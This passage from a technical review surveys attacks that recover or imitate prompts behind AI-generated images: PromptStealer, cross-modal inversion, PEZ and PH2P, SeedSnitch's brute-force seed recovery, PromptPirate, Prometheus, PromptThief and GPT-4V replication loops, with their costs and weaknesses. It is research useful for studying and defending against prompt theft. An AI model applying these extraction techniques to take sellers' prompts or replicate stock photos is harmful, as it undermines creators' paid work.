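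PromptStealer recovered fewer modifiers on other data. The overlap was 0.30 on 1,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, another public collection of Stable Diffusion prompts, and 0.22 on ten prompts from the marketplaces PromptBase and PromptDB. The text similarity for the marketplace prompts was 0.63. People still considered the pictures quite similar, with a rating of 4.05, so a buyer who only wants a picture like the sample might be satisfied with a prompt that lacks most of the seller's modifiers. The image similarity for these prompts was 0.83, the same as for the captioner trained on Lexica, whose modifier overlap was only 0.08. Ten prompts are too few to estimate how exposed marketplace prompts are in general.

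### Where PromptStealer fails

Most of the failures that Shen and colleagues examined were errors in the subject. PromptStealer output "a young man" when the prompt named the comic-book character Jughead Jones, and labelled a Havanese dog a Maltese terrier. An attacker who recognises the character or the breed can correct the subject by hand, and in both cases this correction produced images much closer to the target. Because attackers can fix the subject this way, the same paper's defence, PromptShield, is designed to mislead the modifier classifier instead of the captioner.

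The subject also affects human ratings more than it affects image similarity. When Shen and colleagues kept the modifier classifier but used BLIP without the extra training on subjects, image similarity fell only from 0.80 to 0.79, while the human rating fell from 4.45 to 3.55.

Missing modifiers are much harder to correct, because an attacker can't easily tell from the picture which ones are absent. The classifier can never return a modifier outside its list, which excludes about 90 percent of the distinct modifiers in the collection. Most of these are rare, so leaving them out has little effect on average. Cutting the list further, from 7,672 modifiers to 1,109, only reduced text similarity from 0.70 to 0.67. But a seller's most distinctive phrase is likely to be rare, and PromptStealer is best at recovering the modifiers that are easiest to guess without it.

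A fixed list and a fixed set of training images also go out of date quickly. PromptStealer's training images came from early versions of Stable Diffusion. When Shen and colleagues generated new targets with known versions, modifier overlap was 0.43 for version 1.4 and 0.45 for version 1.5, but only 0.32 for version 2.0, which came out after they had collected their data. On a few images from Midjourney and DALL-E 2, PromptStealer still found common modifiers such as "octane render" and "volumetric lighting", but couldn't reliably identify the artists.

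An attacker does slightly better with several pictures from the same prompt. When the attacker combined the modifiers found in all the pictures and kept the best subject, text similarity rose from 0.70 to 0.77 and the human rating from 4.45 to 4.65. Modifier overlap barely changed, from 0.43 to 0.44. Combining the lists adds correct modifiers that were missing from a single picture's list, but it also adds the mistakes from every picture.

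### One method for text and images

PromptStealer depends on the division of a prompt into subject and modifiers, a format that only image prompts have. *Cross-Modal Prompt Inversion* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) drops this division and uses the same procedure for text and images. As with output2prompt, the attacker first trains an inverter on known prompts and the target model's outputs, a step the paper calls direct inversion, or DI. The attacker then fine-tunes the inverter with reinforcement learning, in which it writes complete prompts and receives a reward or penalty for each. The result is DI+FT, which Deng and colleagues later call DI-FT.

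The reward depends on the BLEU score between the recovered prompt and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score is above 0.5, the reward equals the score. Otherwise, the inverter gets a penalty of 1 minus the score, so a score of 0.4 brings a penalty of 0.6.

The formula for this reward compares only prompts, although Ye and colleagues sometimes describe it as based on the consistency of the outputs. They leave out the outputs because one prompt can produce very different results, especially with images, which would make the reward too erratic to learn from. Comparing only prompts also lets the procedure work for both language and image models, since both take text prompts.

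The text inverter starts from T5, while a separate image inverter starts from BLIP-2, a successor to BLIP. Another version, for video prompts, substitutes a model that can process video. In one example, training an image inverter took about 1,550 images and just over two hours on a single consumer graphics card.

For text, Ye and colleagues aim to recover only the wording of the prompt, because it may contain private information such as a patient's symptoms. For images, they also want the recovered prompt to produce a similar picture.

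On text from the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset, DI+FT reached a BLEU score of 0.593, compared with 0.383 for simply asking GPT-4o mini for the prompt. Output2prompt scored 0.256, but the comparison may be unfair to that method, which works best with dozens of replies to each prompt.

The image experiments used two kinds of prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Some were COCO captions, used to generate new pictures, and others were real users' prompts from Lexica. In the table, BERTScore measures similarity in wording by comparing the meaning of each word in its context, and CLIP image similarity measures how alike the pictures are. PEZ is a method that searches for a prompt token by token and often returns gibberish.

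| Method | Wording, COCO captions | Pictures, COCO captions | Wording, Lexica prompts | Pictures, Lexica prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.802 | 0.709 | 0.792 | 0.689 |
| PromptStealer | 0.862 | 0.776 | 0.853 | 0.806 |
| DI | 0.948 | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.808 |
| DI+FT | 0.951 | 0.842 | 0.932 | 0.811 |

BERTScore has a narrow range in practice, as PEZ's scores of about 0.8 show. A score of 0.93 doesn't mean that 93 percent of the words are right.

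COCO captions are easy to recover because the target prompt is itself a plain description of the image, whereas a typical Lexica prompt also has modifiers that a plain caption leaves out. An inverter trained on COCO captions only has to describe the picture in the same style. DI+FT recovered "A small plane is taking off from a grassy field" word for word, while PromptStealer described a small airplane landing on a grassy field near a forest.

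On the Lexica prompts, which are closer to what people sell, DI+FT improved the wording score from PromptStealer's 0.853 to 0.932, but image similarity only rose from 0.806 to 0.811. This is the reverse of the T-GPS result, where a stronger attacking model brought the outputs closer to the target without improving the recovered text prompts. Deng and colleagues later re-scored both image methods and also found that the methods' gains in wording didn't lead to a closer match in style.

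Ye and colleagues also applied their inverters to outputs from Claude 3 Haiku and DALL-E 3 without retraining them. They report that the inverters recovered nearly all the main keywords, but they give only examples, so it isn't clear how often this works.

The examples show that when the output leaves part of the prompt uncertain, both text and image inverters fill the gap with whatever usually appeared there in their training data. One target prompt asked for a painting of a woman by "artgerm and greg rutkowski and raymond swanland". DI+FT recovered almost the entire prompt, but replaced Swanland with Alphonse Mucha. In Shen and colleagues' Lexica collection, the phrase "artgerm and greg rutkowski and alphonse mucha" appears 6,237 times.

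The same tendency can produce a correct answer. In one medical example, a patient mentioned a diagnosis of osteomyelitis, a bone infection, and asked which drugs to take. The reply listed only drugs, yet the inverter recovered the question, including the name of the disease. It must have learned to connect those drugs with osteomyelitis during training, perhaps from a very similar conversation. Someone without the original prompt can't easily tell a correct guess like this from a wrong one like Mucha.

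## Searching for a prompt by generating and comparing images

PromptStealer and DI+FT write a prompt in one pass without testing it. A search method instead proposes a prompt, measures how well it fits the target image, then changes it and measures again. The result depends mainly on which prompts the method can propose and how it scores them.

Some searches use gradients, which show how a small change to each number in the input would affect the score. The search can then make changes that are likely to improve the score, but it needs white-box access to whichever model computes it.

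### Textual inversion learns an embedding

Textual inversion, which Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, developed, is a way to show an image model a new object or style. They didn't design it for stealing prompts, but later methods build on the same idea. A text encoder begins by replacing each token of a prompt with an embedding. Textual inversion adds a made-up word, S*, to the vocabulary and looks for the embedding that makes it mean, for instance, one particular teapot. The user supplies three to five pictures of the teapot, and the method repeats these steps:

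1. It adds random noise to one of the pictures.
2. It gives the image model a neutral prompt, such as "A photo of S*", and the model predicts the noise.
3. It adjusts the embedding of S* to make the prediction more accurate, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

After about 5,000 rounds, the embedding should be close to

v* = argminᵥ E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, v)‖²

where ε is the noise that the method added, ε̂ is the model's prediction, zₜ is the noisy picture, t is the noise level, v is the embedding of S*, and E is the average over pictures, noise and noise levels.

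The embedding can hold details that are hard to put into words. Gal and colleagues asked people to describe several objects well enough for an artist to recreate them. Pictures generated from these descriptions missed features, such as the color pattern on a teapot, that textual inversion captured much better.

This is a strength for image replication, but it doesn't help recover the prompt. The result is a list of numbers that usually doesn't correspond to any word, so an attacker can't type it into Midjourney and an investigator can't compare it with a seller's text.

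### PEZ and PH2P convert embeddings to real tokens

Replacing each learned embedding with that of the nearest token produces words, but it can lose the meaning. Suppose (with invented numbers) that "watercolor" has the embedding (4, 0), "ink" has (0, 4) and "invoice" has (2, 1). A search finds that (2, 2), halfway between "watercolor" and "ink", makes the model draw in a mixture of the two. The nearest token is "invoice", at a distance of 1, while "watercolor" and "ink" are each about 2.8 away, so the replacement produces an irrelevant word.

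PEZ, from *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023), reduces this problem by using real tokens throughout the search instead of converting to them only at the end. In each round, it finds the tokens nearest to its current embeddings, scores those tokens, and computes the gradient from them. It then uses that gradient to update the current embeddings, so many small changes can add up until a different token becomes the nearest. In the example, "invoice" would score badly, and the search would gradually move away from it.

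PEZ scores a prompt by its CLIP similarity to the target image. It doesn't generate any images during the search, because that would take far too long. Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues calculate in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) that one standard optimiser would need to generate at least 512 images per step, or more than 1.5 million images for a single prompt over PEZ's usual 3,000 steps.

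The resulting prompts mix words with gibberish. For one picture, PEZ's prompt included "milkyway" and "campfire", the picture's two main elements. On images from Lexica, eight-token prompts from PEZ gave an image similarity of 0.711, compared with 0.762 for CLIP Interrogator, which used up to 77 tokens. Allowing PEZ more tokens always improved its CLIP score, but Stable Diffusion reproduced the original images best from prompts of about 16 tokens.

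PH2P uses the image model's own noise predictions, as textual inversion does, instead of CLIP's score. In *Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting*, Mahajan, Rahman and colleagues (2023) found that the prompt matters much more at some noise levels than at others. They took a picture generated from "A cabin on a snowy mountain in the style of Disney" and measured the model's error with that prompt and with "Two dogs playing". The errors differed clearly only at high noise levels. With only a little noise, they were almost the same, because the cabin was still visible in the picture and the text added little information. PH2P therefore searches only in roughly the noisier half of the process. Like PEZ, it scores real tokens while updating the embeddings behind them.

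On COCO photographs, PH2P's prompts gave an image similarity of 0.77, compared with 0.72 for PEZ. Both methods recovered little of the wording of real image prompts. On Lexica images, Deng and colleagues measured a text similarity of 0.09 for PEZ and 0.14 for PH2P, compared with 0.69 for PromptStealer.

### When the original prompt gets a lower score

Williams and colleagues tested whether the problem was weak searching or a poor score. They took 100 prompts written by Stable Diffusion users, generated ten images from each, and tried to recover the prompts with PEZ and several other optimisers. For comparison, they used BLIP-2, an ordinary captioning model.

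Every optimiser found prompts that matched the images better than the original prompts did, as measured by CLIP. The searches therefore succeeded at the task they were given, but the original prompt wasn't the best solution to that task. BLIP-2, which captions images without any search, produced text more similar to the original prompts (0.397) than PEZ did (0.346). As with CLIP Interrogator, a better search would probably not help recover the original prompts.

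One original prompt described a friendly goblin with a big nose and wide eyes, covered in branches and moss, and named three artists. The prompt PEZ recovered included "loki", "goofy", "smiling", "creepy" and "orc". Another optimiser used "criticalrole", a single token associated with a lot of fantasy imagery because it is the name of a web series about the game Dungeons & Dragons. These words are reasonable clues to the picture's content but poor evidence of the user's wording. None of the recovered prompts contained the artists' names.

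The optimiser AutoDAN produced much more readable text when it also scored each next word by its probability under a language model. This score acts as a rough prior and raised AutoDAN's text similarity to 0.355. But ordinary English is a poor guide to how people write image prompts, and AutoDAN described the goblin as a character from "Magic Treefolk", which doesn't seem to exist.

### The seed can matter more than the modifiers

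An attacker can avoid relying on CLIP to match text with pictures by generating an image from each candidate prompt and comparing it with the target. But the target also depends on its seed, which the attacker doesn't know. To see how much this matters, Mächtle and colleagues generated two altered versions of each target image for 1,000 prompts, one with a different modifier but the same seed, and one with the same prompt but a different seed. The table gives the approximate median distances from the target, where lower means more similar.

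| Change | Latent error | LPIPS | CLIP distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One modifier | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| The seed | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.19 |

Latent error is the mean squared difference between two images in the compressed form that Stable Diffusion denoises. On all three measures, changing the seed made a bigger difference than changing a modifier, so a perfect prompt with the wrong seed would typically score worse in a search than a slightly wrong prompt with the right seed.

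Mächtle and colleagues found that the starting noise had to be within a mean squared error of about 0.1 of the original for modifiers to have more influence than the remaining difference in noise. Their best reconstruction by optimisation had an error of 1.00, compared with 2.00 for a random seed, so they looked for the exact seed.

### SeedSnitch tries every seed

Many image tools are built on PyTorch, a machine learning library. When PyTorch generates noise on a CPU, it uses only the last 32 bits of the seed. This leaves 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible starting points, even if the tool displays longer seeds. For example, seeds 7 and 4,294,967,303 produce identical noise because they differ by 2³².

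SeedSnitch, the tool that Mächtle and colleagues built, can try all of these seeds because a finished image retains traces of its starting noise. The tool converts the target image to its compressed form, generates the noise for each seed, and computes the mean squared error between the two. The correct seed gives a clearly lower error than the others. Each check is very fast because it requires neither the prompt nor any generated images. To save more time, SeedSnitch first compares about an eighth of the noise values, then checks only the best candidates more thoroughly.

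The paper's headline claim is that SeedSnitch can recover about 95 percent of seeds in 140 minutes each. This combines two experiments on images from CivitAI, a site where people share AI-generated pictures:

- For 895 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the researchers mixed the real seed with 100,000 random ones. SeedSnitch picked the real seed 95 percent of the time.
- For 50 images whose noise they knew came from a CPU, they searched all 4.3 billion seeds. SeedSnitch found every seed, taking about 140 minutes per image on two server processors.

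The combined claim is plausible, since 95 percent of the 895 seeds also fell within the 32-bit range, but nobody ran the full search on all 895 images. The failures may be images that people edited after generating them, or images whose noise came from another generator.

The weakness affects every version of some popular tools but only certain configurations of others. For example, only the Mac version of AUTOMATIC1111 is vulnerable. The reference code for Stable Diffusion 3.5 was even easier to attack because it chose seeds only between 0 and 100,000. SeedSnitch recovered all 1,000 test seeds from that range in about 85 seconds each.

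### PromptPirate breeds lists of modifiers

With the seed known, PromptPirate searches for the modifiers using a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters good candidates over many generations. PromptStealer's captioning model supplies the subject, unless the attacker already knows it. The search then works as follows:

1. It creates 150 random lists of 3 to 12 modifiers, using only modifiers that appear in at least 1 percent of the training prompts.
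2. It adds each list to the subject, generates an image with the recovered seed, and measures the latent error from the target image.
3. It draws small groups of lists at random and picks the best list in each group as a parent.
4. It joins the start of one parent to the end of another, and randomly replaces, adds or removes a few modifiers.
5. It copies the best 5 percent of the lists unchanged into the next generation and returns to step 2, for 25 generations in all.

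For example, one parent might be "oil painting, soft light, 8k" and the other "watercolor, by mucha, sharp focus". Cutting the first after "soft light" and the second after "watercolor" gives "oil painting, soft light, by mucha, sharp focus". The search can therefore keep two modifiers that work well together but that a greedy search might never combine.

The search evaluates about 3,750 candidates, which took 62 minutes per image on an A100 graphics card. Adding a full seed search brings the total to more than three hours for one prompt.

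Mächtle and colleagues compared PromptPirate with other methods on 100 Lexica prompts. They generated images from the original and recovered prompts using the same new seeds, so knowing the original seed didn't improve PromptPirate's scores. They report LPIPS as a similarity here, so higher scores are better in every column.

| Method | LPIPS, subject known | Text similarity, subject known | LPIPS, subject unknown | Text similarity, subject unknown |
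|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptStealer | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| PH2P | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| PromptPirate | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

PromptPirate's reported LPIPS gain over the next-best method is 11 percent when the attacker knows the subject and 8 percent otherwise. PromptStealer recovered the prompt text better in both cases, but it had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection as the test prompts.

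In one example, the original prompt for a picture of a female Green Lantern, a comic-book hero, named the artists Artgerm, Greg Rutkowski and Alphonse Mucha. PromptStealer's prompt included all three names, along with a long list of wrong additions. PromptPirate named two other artists, Ruan Jia and Tom Bagshaw, whose names presumably had a similar effect on the picture. An investigator looking for signs of copied text would learn more from PromptStealer's prompt.

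### How much does the right seed help?

The correct seed seems to help PromptPirate less than Mächtle and colleagues imply by calling it essential. When they ran PromptPirate with a wrong seed on 50 prompts, its scores fell by only about 5 percent on average. The same drop in the main test would lower its LPIPS score with a known subject to about 0.49, still above PromptStealer's 0.47.

This is compatible with the large effect of seeds on image distance. If every candidate uses the same wrong seed, they all lose similarity for the same reason. The differences between their scores become noisier but can still reflect the modifiers, so the search is less reliable but still useful.

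Using the right seed should also help show when to stop searching, because the original prompt would then reproduce the target almost exactly. An error close to zero would be much stronger evidence that a prompt is the original than ordinary visual similarity. PromptPirate will rarely reach an error that low, because it can't propose modifiers that appear in fewer than 1 percent of the training prompts.

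This search assumes that the attacker knows the exact image model, its settings and how it generates noise. That may be realistic on CivitAI, where the 50 most-liked uploads that Mächtle and colleagues checked in August 2025 came from only seven models. It is unrealistic for images from Midjourney or DALL-E 3, because outsiders can't run those models on their own computers or inspect the noise. Sellers who use these services are still exposed to other kinds of search.

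### Recovering noise without finding the seed

*Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, July 2026) describes another way to deal with the starting noise. Its method, Dualin, first recovers a prompt without generating any images. A vision-language model describes the content, CLIP picks style phrases from a list, and a language model combines them into several candidate prompts. Dualin keeps the candidate with the highest CLIP similarity to the target image.

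Dualin then runs the image model's denoising process backwards, a technique called DDIM inversion. Starting from the finished picture, the model predicts the noise at each step, and Dualin adds it back until the picture becomes noise. Generating from this noise with the recovered prompt keeps the original layout much better than starting from a random seed.

Dualin does this backward process with an empty prompt, so the recovered noise is the same whatever prompt the first stage found. This makes editing easy, because a user can change "dog" to "cat" while keeping the layout. But the noise therefore doesn't help find the original words. A near-perfect reconstruction from Dualin is weak evidence that its prompt is right, because the noise contains much of the picture's structure. The method also works on photographs.

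### Prometheus tests phrases on a substitute model

*Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* presented an attack called Prometheus at the security conference NDSS in 2026. The attack requires neither the seed nor the model used to generate the target image, and it needs no training for each new target model. The attacker tests prompts on an open model, called a proxy, running on their own computer.

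Like PromptStealer, Prometheus has a fixed list of modifiers, but it also generates new phrases for each image. BLIP produces up to 400 varied captions of the target image, and a language-analysis tool extracts their noun and prepositional phrases. One target showed the superhero Black Panther leaping across city rooftops. An ordinary caption described him only as a hero in black, which could also describe Batman, but the larger set of captions included "Black Panther" and "during a sunset". In the researchers' test, the fixed list covered 77.8 percent of the modifiers in the original prompts, and adding the new phrases raised this to 95.8 percent.

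These phrases are too numerous to test individually by generating images, so Prometheus first ranks them with CLIP. It doesn't score each phrase alone but measures how much the phrase improves a prompt that already contains the subject:

gain = CLIP(subject + phrase, image) − CLIP(subject, image)

If "a hero in a city" scores 0.24 and adding "Black Panther" raises the score to 0.29, the gain is 0.05. The full prompt's CLIP score correlated at 0.65 with its text similarity to the original prompt, compared with 0.37 for phrases scored on their own.

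Prometheus then tries the best phrases one at a time. For each phrase, it generates an image with the proxy and keeps the phrase if the combined improvement in CLIP image similarity and LPIPS exceeds 0.005. It tests up to 200 phrases, a fifth of them from the captions and the rest from the fixed list, and takes about two minutes per prompt. The researchers include CLIP because too much weight on visual details would favor phrases that only imitate chance details produced by the target's random seed.

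### What the Prometheus scores mean

The real-world test used 24 images and prompts from the marketplaces PromptBase and AIFrog. The sellers had made the images with Midjourney, DALL-E, Leonardo.ai and Stable Diffusion. Prometheus had its best image fidelity (CLIP image similarity), 0.912, with ShuttleDiffusion as the proxy, but its prompt fidelity (text-embedding similarity) in that run was 0.798. With FLUX as the proxy, it had its best prompt fidelity, 0.814, and an image fidelity of 0.901.

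With FLUX as the proxy, descriptions written by GPT-4o scored 0.848 on image similarity and 0.776 on text similarity, while PromptStealer scored 0.771 and 0.765. Prometheus scored higher on both measures, but text similarity measures only general meaning. One target prompt asked for two Mickey Mice talking in a concert hall, in a hyperrealistic sculpture style. Prometheus's prompt put the two talking mice on a stage and added phrases such as "orchestra", "pack auditorium" and "hyper realism". The recovered prompt has nearly all of the content, but "orchestra" and "auditorium" are guesses from the picture, and the original wording for the place is missing.

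The researchers also count an attack as successful if its text similarity is above 0.8. By that standard, Prometheus succeeded on 62.5 percent of the marketplace prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 as the proxy, and PromptStealer on 37.5 percent. The set has only 24 prompts, so the difference is about six prompts.

Removing the caption phrases lowered the FLUX scores from 0.901 to 0.882 for images and from 0.814 to 0.796 for prompts. Prometheus would still have beaten GPT-4o without them, so much of its advantage probably comes from testing phrases on the proxy. Most of the benefit came from the first 100 tests, and raising the limit to 300 added little.

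### PromptThief learns to write prompts, then tests them

PromptThief, a three-part attack that Deng and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, combines training on known prompts with a short search. They designed it after concluding that earlier attacks often miss the phrases that most influence the image.

The first stage is a supervised warm-up. The attacker trains LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model that takes images as input and generates text, on Lexica images paired with their prompts. This teaches it what image prompts usually look like.

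Next comes reinforcement learning. For each training image, the model writes a group of prompts, and each one receives a reward:

reward = 0.5 × text similarity + 0.5 × word overlap

Text similarity is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the written prompt and the original, and word overlap is the Jaccard similarity between their tokens. Deng and colleagues added word overlap because training on text similarity alone was unstable. If three prompts receive rewards of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, training makes the third more likely and the first less likely, because it compares each reward with the group's average. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from what it learned in the warm-up.

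The third part is a search on the target model, which starts from a new image and doesn't require the original prompt:

1. The trained model describes the image ten times, each time giving a subject and several modifiers.
2. The attacker generates an image for each proposed subject and keeps the one whose style is most similar to the target's.
3. Modifiers that appear in more than half of the ten descriptions go straight into the prompt.
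4. The attacker adds the other modifiers one at a time, starting with the most frequent, and uses style similarity to decide which to keep. The search stops when the prompt reaches 77 tokens.

This typically takes 30 to 67 queries and costs about $0.27 per prompt. Training costs another $357 in rented computing time. At the average listed price of $3.99, an attacker would have to steal about 96 prompts to recover that expense, assuming every stolen prompt was as useful as the one on sale.

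### What each part of PromptThief adds

Deng and colleagues tested different combinations of the three parts on Lexica prompts.

| Parts used | Image similarity | Text similarity | Style similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Warm-up | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Warm-up and reinforcement learning | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Search only | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| All three | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

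Adding the search to the trained model raised text similarity from 0.50 to 0.69, even though the search compares only images. PEZ also optimises a prompt to fit the image, but it produced gibberish. PromptThief probably avoids this because it chooses among phrases that a trained model has proposed, often several times, so each phrase is already plausible as part of a prompt before the search tests how well it suits the image.

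PromptThief and PromptStealer both had a text similarity of 0.69 in this test, but PromptThief had a higher image similarity, at 0.89 compared with 0.75.

The test prompts may also have been in the training data. Deng and colleagues report training on 61,467 pairs, which is the size of the entire Lexica collection, and testing on 12,293 pairs from the same collection. This may just be an error in the description, but if they did train on all 61,467 pairs, the model had already seen the test prompts and the scores are too high.

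The marketplace test avoids this problem but has only ten prompts. PromptThief's text similarity there was 0.63 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.71 with DALL-E 3, compared with 0.55 and 0.63 for PromptStealer. The attack works better when the attacker knows which model to query. When the researchers searched for a prompt using one of these models and tested it on the other, image similarity fell from 0.89 to about 0.80 and text similarity fell to between 0.53 and 0.59.

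PromptThief had trouble with realistic photographic styles. It tended to replace detailed descriptions of the light with a general phrase such as "cinematic lighting", and in one case it left out a bookshelf in the background.

### What each method optimises

The table separates searches that reward the original words from those that reward only a match with the picture.

| Method | What it optimises | What the attacker needs | What this favors |
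|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | Noise prediction on sample images | The image model's weights | Only the picture, since it returns no words |
| PEZ | CLIP similarity between prompt and image | CLIP's weights | The picture's content, even with gibberish |
| PH2P | Noise prediction at high noise levels | The image model's weights | The picture's content, even with gibberish |
| PromptPirate | Latent error between images | The exact model, its settings and the seed | The picture, using common modifiers |
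| Dualin | CLIP similarity for the prompt, and separately the starting noise | An open image model | The picture, with a readable prompt |
| Prometheus | CLIP image similarity and LPIPS | Any capable open image model | The picture, using plausible phrases |
| PromptThief | Text similarity and word overlap in training, then style similarity | Known prompts for training, and queries to the target model | The original words in training, then the picture's style |

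## Replicating an image with a different prompt

PromptThief and Prometheus compare pictures as a way of getting closer to a seller's prompt. In image replication, only the picture matters.

In 2024, Naseh and colleagues built an attack to replicate an image with a different prompt. They tested it on images from Midjourney and DALL-E 3 and on Getty stock photographs, and estimated the cost of each replica.

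### Borrowing words from similar pictures

Midjourney's users made their pictures on a Discord server, where anyone who joined could see the prompts along with the results. Naseh and colleagues collected about 19 million of these generations, and their attack draws on them in four steps:

1. A version of CLIP, fine-tuned on 2 million of the prompt-image pairs, searches 5 million stored examples for the prompts and pictures closest to the target. The attacker takes names and keywords from the matching prompts.
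2. A classifier scores about 1,800 common modifiers for the target and passes on the top 20.
3. GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that can interpret images, receives the target, the names, the keywords and the modifiers. It picks the ones that fit and writes a prompt of 15 to 50 tokens.
4. The attacker generates a picture from this prompt. GPT-4V compares it with the target and revises the prompt to reduce the differences in subject, theme and style. This step repeats for a few rounds.

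The first step supplies the names that ordinary captions lack. To test the fine-tuned CLIP model, the researchers gave it 10,000 pictures and a pool of their prompts. It ranked the true prompt first for 91.7 percent of the pictures, compared with 80.2 percent for the original CLIP. Fine-tuning on only 500,000 pairs gave 90.0 percent, so an attacker could manage with much less data. But the true prompt was always in the pool, which makes the test far easier than writing the prompt from scratch.

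### Results in seven settings

The researchers compared the attack with BLIP-2 captions and CLIP Interrogator. The attacker had several images from the same prompt in some settings and only one in others. Each cell below lists CLIP image similarity, then the average human rating on a 1-to-5 scale.

| Target and generator | Targets | BLIP-2 | CLIP Interrogator | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
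| Midjourney, several pictures | 150 | 0.848 / 3.40 | 0.887 / 3.88 | 0.895 / 4.36 |
| Midjourney, one picture | 50 | 0.748 / 3.60 | 0.844 / 4.04 | 0.884 / 4.52 |
| DALL-E 3, several pictures | 50 | 0.853 / 4.16 | 0.857 / 3.68 | 0.888 / 4.56 |
| DALL-E 3, one picture | 50 | 0.793 / 2.80 | 0.801 / 2.84 | 0.896 / 4.08 |
| Midjourney target, DALL-E 3 replica, several pictures | 30 | 0.798 / 3.80 | 0.817 / 4.04 | 0.859 / 4.40 |
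| Midjourney target, DALL-E 3 replica, one picture | 30 | 0.791 / 3.04 | 0.822 / 3.28 | 0.886 / 4.08 |
| Getty photograph, Midjourney replica | 30 | 0.752 / 3.80 | 0.748 / 3.92 | 0.803 / 4.36 |

The attack came first on both measures in every row, though only narrowly on CLIP similarity in the first row. The ratings are a rough guide because five people rated only five targets per setting. A rating of 4 meant the replica had the same content with minor variations, and a 5 meant it closely resembled the original even in style and fine details.

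Naseh and colleagues conclude that having several target pictures helps, but of the three pairs of settings, the attack's CLIP score rose only for Midjourney, from 0.884 to 0.895. It fell from 0.896 to 0.888 for DALL-E 3 and from 0.886 to 0.859 when the generators differed. Human ratings fell for Midjourney and improved in the other two pairs. The settings also used different numbers of targets, so this experiment can't establish whether having several helps.

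Extra outputs help with recovering a prompt, but they can make replication harder, because one prompt has to suit all the pictures. One of the worst results was for a prompt that specified only "adult kids with black hairs talking" in a real image. This was so vague that Midjourney's pictures varied too much for a single description to fit them all.

The paper also states that every method did worse when the attacker used a different generator from the original's. That was true of the full attack when it used several pictures, but with one picture it scored 0.886, slightly above the 0.884 it scored when Midjourney made both the target and the replica. A seller therefore can't assume that a thief needs access to the same model.

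Photographs had the lowest CLIP score, but people rated replicas of them as highly as replicas of the Midjourney targets in the first row. In a separate comparison on photographs, DALL-E 3 scored 0.828 and Midjourney 0.813, although the paper's main results give 0.803 for Midjourney. The researchers found Midjourney's pictures more lifelike despite the lower score.

Names caused some of the failures. One target prompt described water pouring over the actress Awkwafina. The first step of the attack found her name and passed it to GPT-4V, which wrote a prompt naming Constance Wu instead. Another target prompt named four men whom Midjourney couldn't depict, so even the correct names wouldn't have helped.

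### What a replica costs

Naseh and colleagues estimate that a replica made with Midjourney costs about $0.09 for GPT-4V's input and output text, $0.03 for its input images, and $0.12 for image generation. These add up to $0.24, close to the $0.235 they report. With DALL-E 3, image generation costs $0.16 and the reported total is $0.275.

These figures cover four prompts per target. The first uses 900 input tokens and each of the three revisions uses 1,165, which gives the paper's total of 4,395. The attack reached its best similarity after about 2.7 rounds on average, and some photographs needed only one or two rounds for an acceptable copy, so an attacker could spend less.

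The researchers put the price of a traded prompt at $3 to $7 and a stock photograph at $50 to $500. A replica would cost less than a tenth as much as the prompt and about 1/200 to 1/2,000 as much as the photograph. Their estimate for the replica leaves out the cost of collecting the data, training the classifier and fine-tuning CLIP on four A100 graphics cards. These one-off costs matter much less to someone replicating thousands of pictures than to someone who wants one.

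The savings also depend on what the buyer needs. A generated picture of a beach can replace a stock photograph in an advertisement, but a newspaper that needs a photograph of a real event can't use a replica.

### Turning differences into phrases

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already used GPT-4V in a similar loop. Their system, *Idea2Img*, turns a user's idea, given in words and sometimes reference pictures, into an image. GPT-4V drafts several prompts, chooses the best resulting picture, describes its flaws and revises the prompt. A record of earlier attempts helps it avoid words that don't work with the image model.

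The results don't measure replication because the aim was to design new pictures, but they show when revising a prompt helps. For 104 ideas, users chose between pictures from a person's prompt, GPT-4V's first prompt and its revised prompt. With the image model SDXL, they chose the revised version 56.7 percent of the time and the first version 29.8 percent. With the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, the revised version led the first by only 4.8 percentage points, likely because corrections only help if the image model can follow them.

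*Reverse Prompt* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of loop to replication. Its method, ARPO, starts with a BLIP-2 caption and generates a picture from it. One model lists the differences between this picture and the target, and another turns them into short phrases, such as "light blue silky bow tie". A greedy search then builds the next prompt from the old and new phrases, choosing those that most improve the prompt's CLIP similarity to the target. Because the search reconsiders the old phrases in every round, ARPO can drop one that turned out to be a mistake, which CLIP Interrogator can't do.

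The test used 50 AI-generated images and 50 paintings and photographs. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, ARPO's replicas had a CLIP image similarity of 0.830, compared with 0.806 for CLIP Interrogator and 0.781 for a single description by GPT-4V. ARPO's score fell to 0.787 when Ren and colleagues used every suggested phrase instead of selecting some, so many of the suggestions were wrong or useless, and much of the benefit came from selecting among them.

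The prompts also worked on other generators. Those developed with Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.816 on SDXL and 0.804 on PixArt-α. In a user study, 50 people ranked seven replicas of each of 40 target images, and they ranked those from the two versions of ARPO highest.

With GPT-4V, ARPO costs just under $1 per image. A more detailed version costs about $4 and was only slightly better. The cheaper version could cost less than buying a stock photograph, but $4 is about the average listed price of a prompt on PromptBase, so using the detailed version instead of buying a prompt would save nothing.

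### Breeding whole descriptions

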